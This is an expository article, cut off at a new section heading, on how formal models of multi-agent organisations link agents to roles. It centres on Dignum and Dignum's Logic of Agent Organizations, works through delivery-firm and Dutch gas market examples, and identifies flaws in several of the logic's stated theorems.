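# Role-enacting agents in formal models of organisations: who may play a role, and what playing it adds

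## Agents, roles and capabilities in models of organisations

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment. In this literature, an agent is anything that can change some facts in the world by acting, such as a person, a program or a robot. Researchers who design such systems often describe them as organisations. They define positions, called roles, such as driver, supervisor or auctioneer, and specify how the roles relate to one another, but leave open who will fill them. A role-enacting agent is an agent considered as the player of a particular role. The theory of role-enacting agents deals with how a formal model connects an agent to a role, which capabilities the agent must have beforehand, and which ones it acquires by playing the role.

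### Why designers borrowed roles

The older way to design a multi-agent system starts from the agents. The designer specifies what each agent knows and how it behaves, and the behaviour of the whole system follows from their interactions. Dignum and Dignum (2018), in *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, quote the computer scientist Nick Jennings as saying that predicting the behaviour of the overall system from its components is extremely difficult and sometimes impossible, because unwanted behaviour often emerges from the interactions.

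Human organisations have long stayed stable as people come and go, partly by attaching tasks and lines of command to posts instead of persons. A firm can replace its sales manager, for example, without redrawing its organisation chart. Dignum and Dignum take three uses of structure from organisation theory. It keeps an organisation stable over time, carries information to those who must decide, and coordinates work across different parts of the organisation. *A framework for formal modeling and analysis of organizations* (Jonker, Sharpanskykh and colleagues, 2007) points out two further benefits for software. A structure can limit which agents need to interact at all, and it lets a designer write down goals of the whole system that no single agent need be aware of.

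Jonker and colleagues use the example of a large Dutch logistics company, in which a load manager assigns orders to trucks and drivers, a fleet manager keeps in contact with the drivers on the road, and a driver delivers the goods. They define a role as a subset of what the organisation does, abstracted from the agents who do it. This lets an analyst check the role structure for consistency before any agent fills a role. Other models also separate roles from agents. AGR (Agent-Group-Role), for instance, treats roles and groups as entities in their own right, independent of the agents' internal workings, as *Institutional AI* (2026) notes in its survey of the field.

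When one team builds both the organisation and the agents, the system is closed, and separating the two is mostly a convenience. The team can write each agent as a refinement of a role, which guarantees that the agent has the right capabilities and pursues the right objectives. In an open system, agents built by outsiders may enter and leave, so the designer loses these guarantees.

Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use a stricter test of openness. They call a system open if the internal architecture of its members is not publicly known, if the members do not necessarily share a notion of what is good for the whole, and if nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions in advance. A separate protocol covers entering and leaving, so a system with fixed membership could still count as open. In practice, open membership and openness in this sense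 tend to go together, because the designer cannot inspect a stranger's program. Their example is a version of NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods on the internet, in which a merchant may advertise too much and a consumer's payment may not clear.

When an organisation is open, its model has to describe the link between agent and role. The designer cannot read an agent's code, and so needs a rule for deciding whether the agent is fit for a role. The designer also cannot assume that the agent shares the role's objectives, or describe the agent's conduct through its internal steps. The designer can only describe the agent's observable effects on the world, and most of the formalism below is used for this.

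### The basic vocabulary

A model of an organisation represents finitely many basic facts, called domain facts, such as "the parcel is at the depot" or "the parcel is delivered". Dignum and Dignum defend the limit to finitely many facts as practical, since the facts that matter to an organisation usually fit in a finite database.

A capability is control over a fact, meaning that the agent can make the fact true or false when circumstances allow. Dignum and Dignum assume that an agent that controls a fact also controls its negation. This assumption is simple, but it does not fit every case, since a courier who can deliver a parcel cannot always reverse the delivery.

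The enactment relation records which agent plays which role at a given moment. Several papers write it *rea*, for "role-enacting agent". One agent may play several roles at once, and several agents may share a role. The relation may change over time as agents join, leave or swap roles.

An entry condition states which capabilities an agent must have to play a role. In the logistics company, a driver must hold a certain type of licence and have acceptable medical test results, and a load manager must have worked for at least three years as a senior manager in logistics. Jonker and colleagues let an agent take a role only if the agent has a matching capability for each of the role's requirements. They count credentials and experience as capabilities, as well as control over a fact, but models differ a good deal in what they count as a capability.

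A role-given capability is one that an agent has only while it plays a role. The chief executive of a company can direct the sales manager and the production manager to raise sales. After resigning, that person still has the same skills but can no longer direct either manager.

### Four senses of "can"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "can". In *Towards formal semantics for reorganization*, an earlier paper whose model had no roles, Dignum and Dignum (2006) complained that authors used "ability" to mean competence, favourable conditions, both together, or even the absence of a prohibition. Four terms distinguish these meanings.

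A lorry driver with the skill to drive has the capability to deliver goods, even while on holiday. Ability is capability together with a present opportunity to use it. The driver has the ability to deliver goods when at work with a loaded lorry and an open road. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) instead uses "ability" for all potential action, such as that of a lion in a zoo, which can catch a zebra although it never does. In the terms used here, the lion has the capability but lacks the ability, because no zebra is within reach.

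Permission depends on what the rules allow. A driver who has used up the day's legal driving hours may still be able to make one more delivery, but is not permitted to.

Institutional power is the standing to bring about an official fact that others cannot. The standard illustration comes from David Makinson and is cited by Artikis and Sergot. A church forbids a priest to marry a member of its religion to a non-member unless both promise to bring up their children in that religion. If the priest performs the ceremony without the promise, the priest may face a reprimand, but the couple are married. The priest therefore has the power to marry them even without permission to use it. A priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony also still has the power, despite being unable to use it.

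This rests on the idea that, within an institution, one act can count as another. Raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid, but a bystander with no standing in the auction who makes the same movement has not bid. Artikis and Sergot apply this to NetBill, where a message accepting a quote obliges the merchant to deliver only if the sender had the power to accept. Such powers commonly come with roles. In a passage quoted in the survey *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot write that, as a standard feature of any norm-governed organisation, selected agents receive roles in which they have the power to conduct its business.

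According to *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, computational systems generally treat a missing permission as if it were a missing power. When a file system refuses an unauthorised command, for example, the forbidden act fails, so a case like the priest's never arises. This design is reasonable for a file system, but as a general model of organisations it leaves out every case in which someone breaks a rule and the result still stands.

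An agent can have the power to do something without the practical ability, and vice versa. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) models an owner who consigns goods to a broker under a contract that empowers the broker to sell them. If the broker goes bankrupt before selling, the power to sell lapses, but the goods are still in the shop and the broker can physically hand them to a buyer. If the broker sells first, the goods are gone but the power to sell them remains until someone revokes it. If a creditor seizes the goods after the owner has given the instruction to sell, the broker is left with a duty that nobody could carry out. The model detects such mismatches, but it does not determine whether a sale by a broker without the power would transfer ownership. That requires a rule of the kind Artikis and Sergot provide.

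### States, transitions and "seeing to it that"

The logics in this field describe the world in terms of states and transitions. A possible state specifies, for every domain fact, whether it holds. The two facts "delivered" and "paid" give four possible states, since each can hold or not. A transition is a step from one state to the next. A state may have several possible next states, because agents can act differently and because some things happen that no agent brought about.

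Suppose the parcel is neither delivered nor paid for, and the world can move on in three ways:

- the driver delivers and the customer does not pay;
- the driver delivers and the customer pays;
- the customer pays and the parcel stays in the van.

"Delivered" then holds in some next state but not in every next state. Without the last of these transitions, it holds in every next state, so delivery is certain whatever the customer does. "In every next state φ" is true at a state *w* if φ is true at each state *w′* to which a transition leads from *w*. The difference between "some" and "every" matters later because, roughly, having an ability requires that some suitable next state exists, while actually getting something done requires that every next state has the result.

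To add who does what to this picture, logicians use an operator, usually written E*ₐ*φ, which reads "agent *a* sees to it that φ" or "agent *a* brings it about that φ". The operator specifies the result but not the means. For example, "The driver sees to it that the parcel is delivered" covers delivery by van, by bicycle or on foot. Other logics of action also record the means, but leaving them out suits open systems, where only the results of an outsider's methods can be observed.

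The idea goes back to the logician Stig Kanger and his student Ingmar Pörn, whose work of the early 1970s Dignum and Dignum take as their starting point. Filipe Santos, Andrew Jones and José Carmo applied it to organisations in 1997 in *Action concepts for describing organised interaction*, where they drew two distinctions that any account of delegated work needs. The first is between direct and indirect action. A driver delivers a parcel directly, while the supervisor who gets the driver to do it delivers it indirectly. The second is between action that succeeds and action that need not succeed, as when the driver sets out and finds the bridge closed.

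The phrase "sees to it that" (abbreviated "stit") has a different origin, in a theory developed by the philosopher Nuel Belnap and his collaborators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) describes this theory as a tree of branching futures. An agent can rule out some futures by acting, but usually cannot pick the one that will happen. Dignum and Dignum use Belnap's name for an operator that they credit to Pörn. This mixture is harmless if one remembers that the two traditions disagree on some points. Belnap's theory, unlike the tradition of Pörn, requires that any combination of the agents' individual choices be jointly possible. Herzig and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this requirement: two people can both decide to walk through a narrow door, but they cannot both succeed at the same moment.

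Herzig and colleagues list the principles that the two traditions share. If an agent brings it about that φ, then φ is true. If an agent brings about φ and also brings about ψ, it brings about both together. An agent that does something is able to do it. The wording of a result makes no difference, so if Zorro and Don Diego Vega are the same man, whoever kills Zorro kills Don Diego Vega.

In the tradition of Pörn, it is also a principle that no agent brings about a logical truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4. It follows that one cannot infer "the driver brings it about that φ" from "the driver brings it about that φ and ψ". Suppose this inference were valid and the driver brings about delivery. "Delivered" is logically equivalent to "delivered, and 2 + 2 = 4", so the driver brings that about as well. By the inference, the driver would then also bring about 2 + 2 = 4, which the principle forbids. Accepting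 both the principle and the inference therefore implies that no agent ever brings anything about.

The older logics also do not represent time, which is a defect when modelling organisations. If bringing about φ implies that φ is already true, then "the parcel is not delivered, and the driver sees to it that it is" is a contradiction, although it describes an ordinary situation. Dignum and Dignum therefore place the result in the next state, so the parcel is undelivered now and delivered in every possible next state. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) makes a related criticism about ability. The older systems let one infer that an agent is able to do something from the fact that it does it, but they give no way to reason about what happens to that ability afterwards, which is mainly what matters to an organisation that admits an agent to a role.

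### Three questions and five accounts

In these terms, the models differ in three ways. The first is what joins an agent to a role, which can be just an entry in a record, an agreement with duties attached, or a change in the agent itself. The second is what the agent must bring to the role, and whether a shortfall bars it from the role, puts it in breach of a rule or only makes it a worse candidate. The third is what the agent gains, which may be control over new facts, new goals, new official standing or nothing at all. There are five main accounts, each with a different emphasis.

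- In the Logic of Agent Organizations of Dignum and Dignum, the unit that acts is an agent in a role, and it may have capabilities that the agent alone lacks.
- On another account each required capability is an obligation that binds the agent for as long as it plays the role, and a gatekeeper, the agent that decides on the organisation's behalf whom to admit, checks for it at the door.
- Capability can also be a matter of degree, in which case each agent has a score for each role and the scores guide the assignment.
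- Enactment can consist in a change to the agent, which takes on the goals and rules of the role and has to fit them together with its own.
- Finally, a role can be a grant of institutional power, as in the work of Artikis and Sergot, where a merchant who leaves the role loses the power to issue quotes that a consumer can accept.

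## The agent in a role as the unit that acts: the Logic of Agent Organizations

In the Logic of Agent Organizations (LAO), the unit that acts is an agent paired with a role it plays. In *A Logic for Agent Organizations* (2007), Virginia and Frank Dignum had agents depend on one another directly, without roles. They added roles in the 2011 journal version, with two rules that connect what an agent controls to the roles it may play.

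Dignum and Dignum wanted a single system that covers the environment, the agents and the structure of the organisation, so they kept their treatment of each part simple. They describe some of these simple treatments as placeholders that fuller theories of power, delegation or responsibility can later replace. The logic extends CTL*, a standard logic of branching time, so it can express that something holds in every next state, or that it will eventually hold whatever course events take.

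### The parts of an organisation

LAO represents an organisation as a list of seven items:

O = (As, R, rea, ≤, D, Obj, K)

Apart from O itself, everything here may differ from one state *w* to the next.

- As(w) is the set of agents that belong to the organisation.
- R(w) is the set of its roles.
- rea(w) is the enactment relation, the record of which agent plays which role.
- ≤ is the dependency relation between roles. "r ≤ q" means that an agent playing r can request or demand a result from an agent playing q, so the superior role stands on the left.
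- D(w) is the set of domain facts that the organisation wants to be true.
- Obj(r,w) is the set of objectives for which role r has to start the work.
- K(w) is the organisation's knowledge, with one list of facts known to be true and another of facts known to be false.

Agents can therefore come and go, and roles can change too, although Dignum and Dignum expect roles to be more stable than agents. They require that every role has power over itself and that power passes down a chain of command. They call the dependency relation a partial order, which would normally prevent two different roles from having power over each other. But their listed requirements do not rule this out, and their gas market model, described below, contains such pairs.

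K works like a central database that every member can read. Dignum and Dignum include it mainly to describe cases in which an agent has a capability the organisation does not know about, so the task goes to the wrong agent. They do not model what individual agents know or believe.

### Three sets of capabilities and two rules

Three functions describe capabilities, and the value of each is a set of domain facts:

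- c(a,w) contains the facts that agent a controls in state w.
- cn(r,w) contains the facts that an agent must control in order to play role r.
- cr(a,r,w) contains the facts that a controls while playing r. It is defined only if a does play r in w.

The entry condition is that a may play r in w only if

cn(r,w) ⊆ c(a,w).

Everything that the role requires must be among the things that the agent already controls. The other rule, which one might call the carry-over rule, is

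c(a,w) ⊆ cr(a,r,w).

An agent keeps all its own capabilities when it takes a role, and may gain more.

Dignum and Dignum impose the entry condition on the model itself, so no state exists in which an unqualified agent holds the role. LAO therefore needs no admission procedure and cannot describe one that goes wrong. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A qualified agent may play the role, but the enactment relation determines whether it does.

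Under the carry-over rule, no role removes a capability. A firm that wanted its auditors to lose the control over payments they had as accountants could not express this in LAO through cr. It might instead forbid auditors to make payments, but LAO does not yet include permissions and prohibitions, which Dignum and Dignum leave to their other work. The rule also does not determine what a role adds. The modeller has to specify this, and because cr depends on the agent as well as the role, the same role may add different things for different agents.

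### The delivery firm

Consider a delivery firm whose model contains three facts: d, the parcel is delivered; v, the van is repaired; and p, the route is approved. Ana controls d, and Ben controls d and v. The role of driver requires d, the role of mechanic requires v, and the role of supervisor requires d and adds p. The roles of driver and mechanic add nothing. If all this stays the same in every state, the letter *w* can be dropped:

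c(Ana) = {d}, c(Ben) = {d, v}

cn(driver) = {d}, cn(mechanic) = {v}, cn(supervisor) = {d}

The entry condition then settles who may play what. The last column lists what the agent controls once it has taken the role.

| Agent | Role | Entry condition | May play it? | Controls in the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | driver | {d} ⊆ {d} | yes | d |
| Ana | mechanic | {v} ⊄ {d} | no | not defined |
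| Ana | supervisor | {d} ⊆ {d} | yes | d, p |
| Ben | driver | {d} ⊆ {d, v} | yes | d, v |
| Ben | mechanic | {v} ⊆ {d, v} | yes | d, v |
| Ben | supervisor | {d} ⊆ {d, v} | yes | d, v, p |

Ben can play all three roles, and by the carry-over rule he still controls the van's repair when he works as a driver. Ana cannot be the mechanic. She can be the supervisor even though she cannot approve a route before she takes the post, because the post adds this ability and does not require it.

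So far this covers single facts, but an organisation may also want a combination, such as "the parcel is delivered and the route is approved". Dignum and Dignum therefore define capability for compound results. They collect the formulas that an agent can make true into a set Σₐ. It contains every fact that the agent controls, the negation of each such fact, and any conjunction of these that is not contradictory. Agent a then has the capability for a result φ in state w, written Cₐφ, if two conditions hold:

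- some formula in Σₐ logically implies φ;
- φ is false in at least one state other than w.

No agent has a capability for a logical truth, because φ must be false somewhere. An agent that controls a basic fact also controls its negation, but because of the other condition, this doesn't always hold for compound results, as Dignum and Dignum pointed out in 2007. For example, Ana controls d, and d implies "d or v", so she has the capability for "d or v". She lacks the capability for its negation, "neither d nor v", because that requires v to be false and she doesn't control v.

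For an agent in a role, the definition of capability, now written Cₐᵣφ, is the same except that cr(a,r,w) replaces c(a,w). Under this definition, Ana controls p, and so has the capability to approve a route, only as supervisor. Without a role, the formulas available to her are built from d alone, and neither d nor its negation implies p. She has the same formulas as a driver. The entry condition excludes her from the role of mechanic. As supervisor, she has p itself among her formulas, p implies p, and there are other states in which the route is not approved.

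### From capability to action

Agents may not use their capabilities, so LAO also labels transitions to record who actually influences events. In the version with roles, each label is an agent-role pair. For example, (Ana, supervisor) means that Ana, in her role as supervisor, contributes to that change. A pair may appear on a transition only if the agent plays the role in the state where the transition starts. A transition may have several labels, or none if no agent contributes to the change.

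Labels with only the agent's name would no longer be enough, since what Ana controls now depends on the role she acts in. Dignum and Dignum also assume that an agent does everything in some role, for the practical reason that they are mainly interested in agents that function completely within the organisation. They mention an all-purpose role for acts outside it, but do not pursue the idea. If Ana uses the van for a private errand, the errand must count in LAO as an act of the driver or the supervisor, or as a change that nobody made.

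The remaining definitions build on one another. For an agent a in a state w, they are:

- **Ability**, Gₐφ: a has the capability for φ, and at least one transition that a influences leads to a state where φ is true.
- **Attempt**, Hₐφ: a has the ability, and every transition that a influences leads to a state where φ is true.
- **Control**, ICₐ: a influences every transition that starts in w.
- **Successful action**, Eₐφ: a attempts φ and is in control.

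If Ana is in control, every possible next step is one that she influences. If she also attempts φ, every one of those steps leads to φ. It follows that φ holds in every next state, as "seeing to it that φ" requires. (Readers of the older literature should note that Santos, Jones and Carmo used the letter G for indirect action and not for ability.)

The definitions for an agent in a role, Gₐᵣφ, Hₐᵣφ, ICₐᵣ and Eₐᵣφ, have the same form. They use the agent's capabilities in that role and count only the transitions labelled with that agent-role pair. The operators without a role subscript use only the agent's own capabilities, but count every transition that the agent influences in any role.

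The Logic of Agent Organizations starts from capability, whereas older logics of agency start from successful action. Dignum and Dignum accept the older principle that doing something implies being able to do it, but they find it uninteresting and ask instead under what circumstances a capability leads to action. Requiring capability also rules out some absurd results, as their 2007 sunrise example shows. Suppose the sun will rise in every next state and Ana influences every transition. If successful action depended only on transitions, Ana would see to it that the sun rises. She does not, because no agent controls the sunrise.

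Dignum and Dignum treat agents as black boxes because the organisation can observe only their outward behaviour, so none of these definitions refers to what an agent intends or the steps it takes. For the same reason, they make capability a condition for an attempt. They argue that if a university had a sociology lecturer teach nuclear physics and the class failed, nobody would call it a serious attempt, however sincerely the lecturer had meant to teach it. They accept that other logics describe attempts better from the individual's point of view.

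This is reasonable for an outside observer, but it gives "attempt" an unusual meaning. An attempt in LAO is a pattern in the transitions and requires no effort from the agent. If all the transitions that an agent influences share a side effect for which it has the capability, the agent also attempts that side effect, whether or not it wants it.

### The firm at work

Suppose that nothing has happened yet, so d, v and p are all false. Ana plays both driver and supervisor, and Ben plays mechanic. There are three possible transitions:

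- Ana, as supervisor, approves the route, and only p becomes true.
- Ana, as driver, delivers the parcel, and only d becomes true.
- Ben, as mechanic, repairs the van, and only v becomes true.

Applying the definitions gives the following.

| Who | Result | Capability | Ability | Attempt | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as supervisor | p | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ana as driver | d | yes | yes | yes | no |
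| Ana as driver | p | no | no | no | no |
| Ana in any role | d | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben as mechanic | v | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben as mechanic | d | yes | no | no | no |

Nobody is in control, so nobody sees to it that anything happens. Ben still has the capability to deliver the parcel while he works as a mechanic, but he lacks the ability, because his only transition leads to a state where the van is repaired but the parcel is not delivered.

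The two rows about Ana and delivery show what the agent-role pairs add. Every transition that Ana influences as a driver leads to delivery, so as a driver she attempts it. If we ignore her roles, she also influences the transition in which she approves the route and delivers nothing, so Ana, regardless of role, does not attempt delivery. If the transitions were labelled only with her name, the model would not distinguish Ana trying to deliver as a driver from Ana doing something else as a supervisor.

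Ana's action succeeds if the example is changed to have only two transitions. She approves the route as supervisor in both, but the van stays broken in one and Ben repairs it in the other. Ana as supervisor now influences both transitions, and both lead to an approved route, so she is in control and sees to it that p. Ben attempts the repair but is not in control, so the van may stay broken.

Yet the statement "Ana sees to it that the route is approved", which does not mention her role, is false in LAO because p is not among her own capabilities. The approval is an act of Ana-as-supervisor, so the unit that acts here is the agent in a role. Dignum and Dignum allow the step from "Ana does it as supervisor" to "Ana does it" only for results that she could control without the role.

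The labels do not record which agent caused which part of a change. If Ana and Ben were both on the label of every transition, and every transition led to delivery, each would count in LAO as seeing to it that the parcel is delivered, even if Ben only waved the van off. This is partly because LAO lets several agents control the same fact. Dignum and Dignum contrast their approach with a logic of cooperation by Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, in which exactly one agent controls each fact. They say this makes the system neat but is not very realistic. When control overlaps, one agent's attempt can fail because of what another does.

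According to Dignum and Dignum, an attempt in LAO can fail only because of such interference, since they leave out the possibility that the environment prevents the result. Their definitions nevertheless permit such failures, because they allow transitions without a label. For example, a bridge may close without any agent acting, and Ana's attempt to deliver then fails.

### Initiative and delegation

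Capabilities do not settle who should start the work. If φ belongs to Obj(r,w), role r is in charge of φ. A role cannot act, however, so Dignum and Dignum have to turn being in charge into a statement about the agents that play the role. They do this with the notion of initiative. Role r has the initiative for φ, written Iᵣφ, if some agent a plays r now and, whatever course events take, there will come a point at which a, acting in r, does one of two things:

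- attempts φ;
- attempts to put some role q in charge of φ.

The logic has a rule that a role in charge of φ also has the initiative for φ. Its players cannot wait to be asked, but they need not succeed, because the definition requires only an attempt.

Dignum and Dignum acknowledge that this is a reduced version of responsibility. They suggest that a richer model would oblige the role's player to take the initiative, instead of guaranteeing that it will. The definition also sets no deadline for "eventually", so a supervisor who first attends to the parcel ten years from now still satisfies it.

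LAO also rules out some ordinary handovers. Suppose the supervisor is in charge of delivery, and Ana, the only supervisor, resigns before doing anything about it. Ben succeeds her and takes care of the parcel the same day. The role had the initiative while Ana held it only if an agent playing it at that time later made the attempt. Ana never does, and Ben did not yet play the role. Since being in charge guarantees initiative, no LAO model allows this sequence of events. A vacant role cannot be in charge of anything either, because initiative requires at least one player. Both results fit poorly with the idea that posts outlast their holders, which was a main reason for introducing roles.

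The power of delegation is the capability to put another role in charge. In Dignum and Dignum's logic, if role r stands above role q in the dependency relation, r is in charge of φ, and agent a plays r, then a, acting in r, has the capability to put q in charge of φ.

Suppose the supervisor in the delivery firm ranks above the driver and the mechanic and is in charge of delivery. Ana is the supervisor and Ben is now the driver. As supervisor, Ana can put the driver in charge of delivery. Like her control over p, this capability comes from her role, not her own skills. It requires "the driver is in charge of d" to be one of the facts that an agent can control. Once she delegates the task, the initiative belongs to the role of driver and so to whoever plays it, currently Ben. Rank alone is not enough for the rule to apply, so the rule does not let Ana delegate van repairs to the mechanic if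 nobody has put the supervisor in charge of them.

A supervisor who attempts to delegate meets the definition of initiative even if the attempt achieves nothing. Dignum and Dignum therefore add a supervising duty, which makes the role responsible again if the agent who received the task fails. In their example, a project leader hands a software module to a programmer who falls ill, and whoever is then the project leader must reassign the work or do it. The formula needs a small repair because, as they define "next", it covers only cases in which the result fails to hold in *every* next state. An attempt rules out those cases because it requires at least one next state in which the result holds. The duty makes sense if "next" refers to the single state that actually follows.

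The Logic of Agent Organizations uses these notions to grade whole organisations. An organisation is *well-defined* if, for everything it desires, some role has the initiative. It is *successful* if it is also capable of everything it desires. It is *good* if, whenever it is capable of a result and some roles have the initiative for it, those roles have a line of command to agents who can achieve the result. It is *efficient* if a role whose own players cannot do a task delegates it to a subordinate role, provided the organisation knows that a player of the subordinate role can do it.

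Calling an organisation "successful" describes its means and responsibilities, and does not imply that it has achieved anything. The definition also omits capabilities that roles add, because Dignum and Dignum define an organisation's capability by pooling what its members control on their own. For the delivery firm, that is d and v. If the firm desired an approved route, it would not count as capable of one, and so would not be successful, even with Ana as supervisor.

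### The Dutch gas market before and after the monopolist

Dignum and Dignum apply the logic to the liberalisation of the Dutch gas market, a scenario they take from an agent-based study by Pelletier, de Snoo and Maruster. The market begins as a hierarchy, which they define as an organisation where a group of managers is responsible for all the objectives and has a chain of command to everyone else. It has four agents, each with one role:

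- the monopolist, a part that the state plays, directs the others and is in charge of providing gas;
- the trader can buy gas, and is in charge of that;
- the shipper can transport gas at high pressure, and is in charge of that;
- the local transport manager looks after the local flow of gas.

The organisation desires only that gas is provided. It also knows that if somebody buys the gas, somebody transports it and somebody manages the local flow, then gas is provided. Dignum and Dignum give the local transport manager the capability "local-flow" but the objective "local-transport", and the example works only if these two names refer to the same fact.

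From this description they derive that the organisation is well-defined, successful and good. It is well-defined because the monopolist is in charge of providing gas and therefore has the initiative for it. It is successful because the other three agents together control everything in the recipe, and it is good because the monopolist can delegate to all three.

Then the monopolist's role disappears. The monopolist had no listed capability to buy, transport or distribute gas, so the organisation keeps all of those capabilities, and the trader, the shipper and the local transport manager could still provide gas together. But no role is now in charge of providing it, and nobody can delegate to anybody else, so by the definitions the organisation is no longer well-defined or successful.

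To repair this, Dignum and Dignum turn the market into a network. They add the provision of gas to the objectives of all three remaining roles, and let each role call on each of the others. They then work through an example:

1. The trader is in charge of providing gas, and so has the initiative for buying it, transporting it and managing the local flow.
2. In that role, the trader has the capability to put the shipper in charge of transport and the local transport manager in charge of local flow, and does both.
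3. Each of the three now has the initiative for a task within its capabilities, and attempts it.
4. All the attempts succeed, and by the recipe gas is provided.

Dignum and Dignum remark that a market without a monopolist will typically require extra capabilities from the parties so that they can coordinate. In the formal model, however, the agents' own capabilities do not change. The additions are powers to delegate, which the trader has only in the role of trader. A change of structure can thus give agents new capabilities without changing the agents themselves. But the case does not test the entry condition, because Dignum and Dignum specify no required capabilities for any of the roles.

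One step in the example goes beyond Dignum and Dignum's own rules. The power of delegation covers passing on an objective that a role already has. The trader is in charge of buying and providing gas, but it passes the shipper the objective of transporting it. Dignum and Dignum rely on the recipe to split the objective into parts, but LAO has no rule for such splitting.

They add that the new network is not efficient, because it has no knowledge of what its agents can do. They expect it to put the wrong roles in charge and to find the right division of work only by exhaustive trial and error. The concern is sensible, but their definition of efficiency does not support the conclusion. It requires delegation only where the organisation *knows* of a capable subordinate, so an organisation that knows nothing about its agents' capabilities counts as efficient.

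The case compares two structures but does not describe the move from one to the other. To describe such moves, Dignum and Dignum (2012) extended LAO with reorganisation actions in *A Formal Semantics for Agent (Re)Organization*, and used them to reason about which changes would preserve or restore an organisation's basic properties.

In the actual market, Gasunie handled both transport and delivery before liberalisation, according to the University of Groningen's *Gas market liberalization impinges on reliability of delivery* (2010). Afterwards it kept transport and the network, while oil companies handled production, and energy companies such as Essent and Nuon sold and delivered the gas. The university describes doctoral research by Menno van Benthem, who simulated the interactions between such parties. He found that the market eventually regulates itself, but that supply can suffer in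 the meantime. Companies do not know each other's plans or their own future market share, so they may put off investments that a secure supply needs, such as underground storage. In LAO's version of the liberalised market, all three roles are in charge of providing gas, so their players are certain to take the initiative sooner or later. The model includes no company that holds back because it is unsure of the others.

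## What follows from that logic, and which of its stated results fail

Dignum and Dignum give the Logic of Agent Organizations 27 axioms, nine rules of inference and 24 theorems, which they call a sketch. They claim soundness, meaning that every axiom holds in all models, but not completeness, which would mean that every formula that holds in all models can be derived. They give few proofs because they think soundness follows directly from the definitions, but for several axioms it does not.

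The formulas below follow the 2018 text and may differ in places from those the journal printed in 2011. The university's record of Dignum and Dignum's journal article doesn't mention a correction, and neither does the abstract of *A Formal Semantics for Agent (Re)Organization*, which builds on the same logic.

One can test a formula by looking for a model that obeys the definitions and makes the formula false. The delivery firm supplies most of these models. Ana controls delivery (d), Ben controls delivery and van repair (v), and the post of supervisor adds control over route approval (p). Assume that every combination of the three facts is a possible state. Eight formulas connect an agent to the same agent in a role:

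| Name | Formula | In words | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | if a plays r, then Cᵣφ → Cₐφ | the player has the capabilities that the role requires | yes |
| A11 | if a plays r, then Cₐφ → Cₐᵣφ | the agent keeps its own capabilities in the role | yes |
| A12 | Cₐφ ∧ Gₐᵣφ → Gₐφ | ability in a role is the agent's own ability, if the agent has the capability itself | yes |
| A13 | if a plays r, then Hₐφ → Hₐᵣφ | what the agent attempts, it attempts in each of its roles | no |
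| A14 | ICₐᵣ → ICₐ | an agent in control through a role is in control | yes |
| T3 | ICₐᵣ ∧ Hₐᵣφ → Hₐφ | an attempt made in a role, with control, is the agent's own attempt | no |
| T4 | Cₐφ ∧ Eₐᵣφ → Eₐφ | success in a role is the agent's own success, if the agent has the capability itself | yes |
| T13 | Eₐᵣφ → Hₐφ | success in a role is the agent's own attempt | no |

### From the agent to its roles

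A10 restates the entry condition. Dignum and Dignum never define Cᵣφ, but the natural reading builds it from the facts that role r requires, just as Cₐφ is built from the facts that agent a controls. A role's player controls every fact the role requires, so any formula that the requirements cover is also available to the player. A11 follows from the carry-over rule in the same way.

A12 and A14 depend on the labels of transitions. Any transition that Ana influences as supervisor also counts as one that Ana influences. If such a transition leads to φ and she has the capability for φ herself, she also has the ability for φ, as A12 requires. If, as supervisor, she influences every transition from the current state, then Ana influences all of them, which gives A14.

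Dignum and Dignum defend A13 with the same observation. If every transition that an agent influences leads to φ, then so does every transition that it influences in one particular role. But an attempt also requires ability, which requires at least one transition. Suppose Ben plays both driver and mechanic, nothing has happened yet, and the only possible next step is that he delivers the parcel as driver.

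1. Ben controls d, so he has the capability to deliver.
2. The only transition that he influences leads to delivery, so he has the ability and attempts it: H_Ben d is true.
3. No transition carries the label (Ben, mechanic), so as mechanic he lacks the ability to deliver.
4. He therefore does not attempt delivery as mechanic, and A13 is false.

Dignum and Dignum note that an agent may have an ability without having it in role r, because it may influence events only through another role. Yet A13 implies that the agent does have the ability in r for anything it attempts, since an attempt in a role requires ability in that role. This is an oversight, and adding Gₐᵣφ as a premise repairs it. A13 would then mean that whatever an agent attempts, it also attempts in any role in which it has the ability. Dropping ability from the definition of an attempt would be worse, because an idle mechanic would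 then attempt everything within his capabilities, including both delivering the parcel and leaving it undelivered.

### From the role back to the agent

T3 goes in the other direction, from what Ana does as supervisor to what Ana does. In the version of the example where Ana, as supervisor, sees to it that the route is approved, she is in control and attempts p in that role.

1. By T3, Ana attempts p without reference to her role.
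2. By A21, which makes capability a condition of every attempt, Ana has the capability for p without reference to her role.
3. But outside the role she controls only d, which does not give her that capability.

Step 3 contradicts step 2, so T3 fails. Dignum and Dignum argue for T3 by correctly pointing out that if Ana is in control as supervisor, she influences no transition outside that role. But this shows only that the same transitions count with and without the role, not that she has the same capabilities.

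T13 is a shorter form of T3, because success in a role consists of an attempt together with control. Either formula, combined with A21, implies that an agent has a capability of its own for anything it achieves in a role. A role could still formally add a capability, but an agent could use it with assured success only if it already had that capability. By A11, Ana could then take her power of approval into the role of driver too. This would remove the distinction that Dignum and Dignum introduced agent-role pairs to make.

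The repair is the premise that T4 already has, namely that the agent has the capability itself:

Cₐφ ∧ ICₐᵣ ∧ Hₐᵣφ → Hₐφ

If a is in control through r, then in r it influences every transition. At least one transition exists, and all of them lead to φ. With Cₐφ as a premise, a therefore meets every condition for attempting φ. By A14, a is also in control, so T4 follows. Dignum and Dignum's own proof of T4 is faulty because it relies on T3.

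T13 may just be a misprint for Eₐᵣφ → Cₐᵣφ, which holds. T12 derives an agent's capability from its success, and T14 derives its attempt from its success. T15 is the version of T14 for roles, but the list has no such version of T12. T3 is harder to explain as a misprint, because Dignum and Dignum also state it in words. The printed T3 also attaches a formula to "in control", which takes none. Still, the definitions are sound on this point, and roles still give agents capabilities once the missing premise is restored.

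### The same gap when results combine

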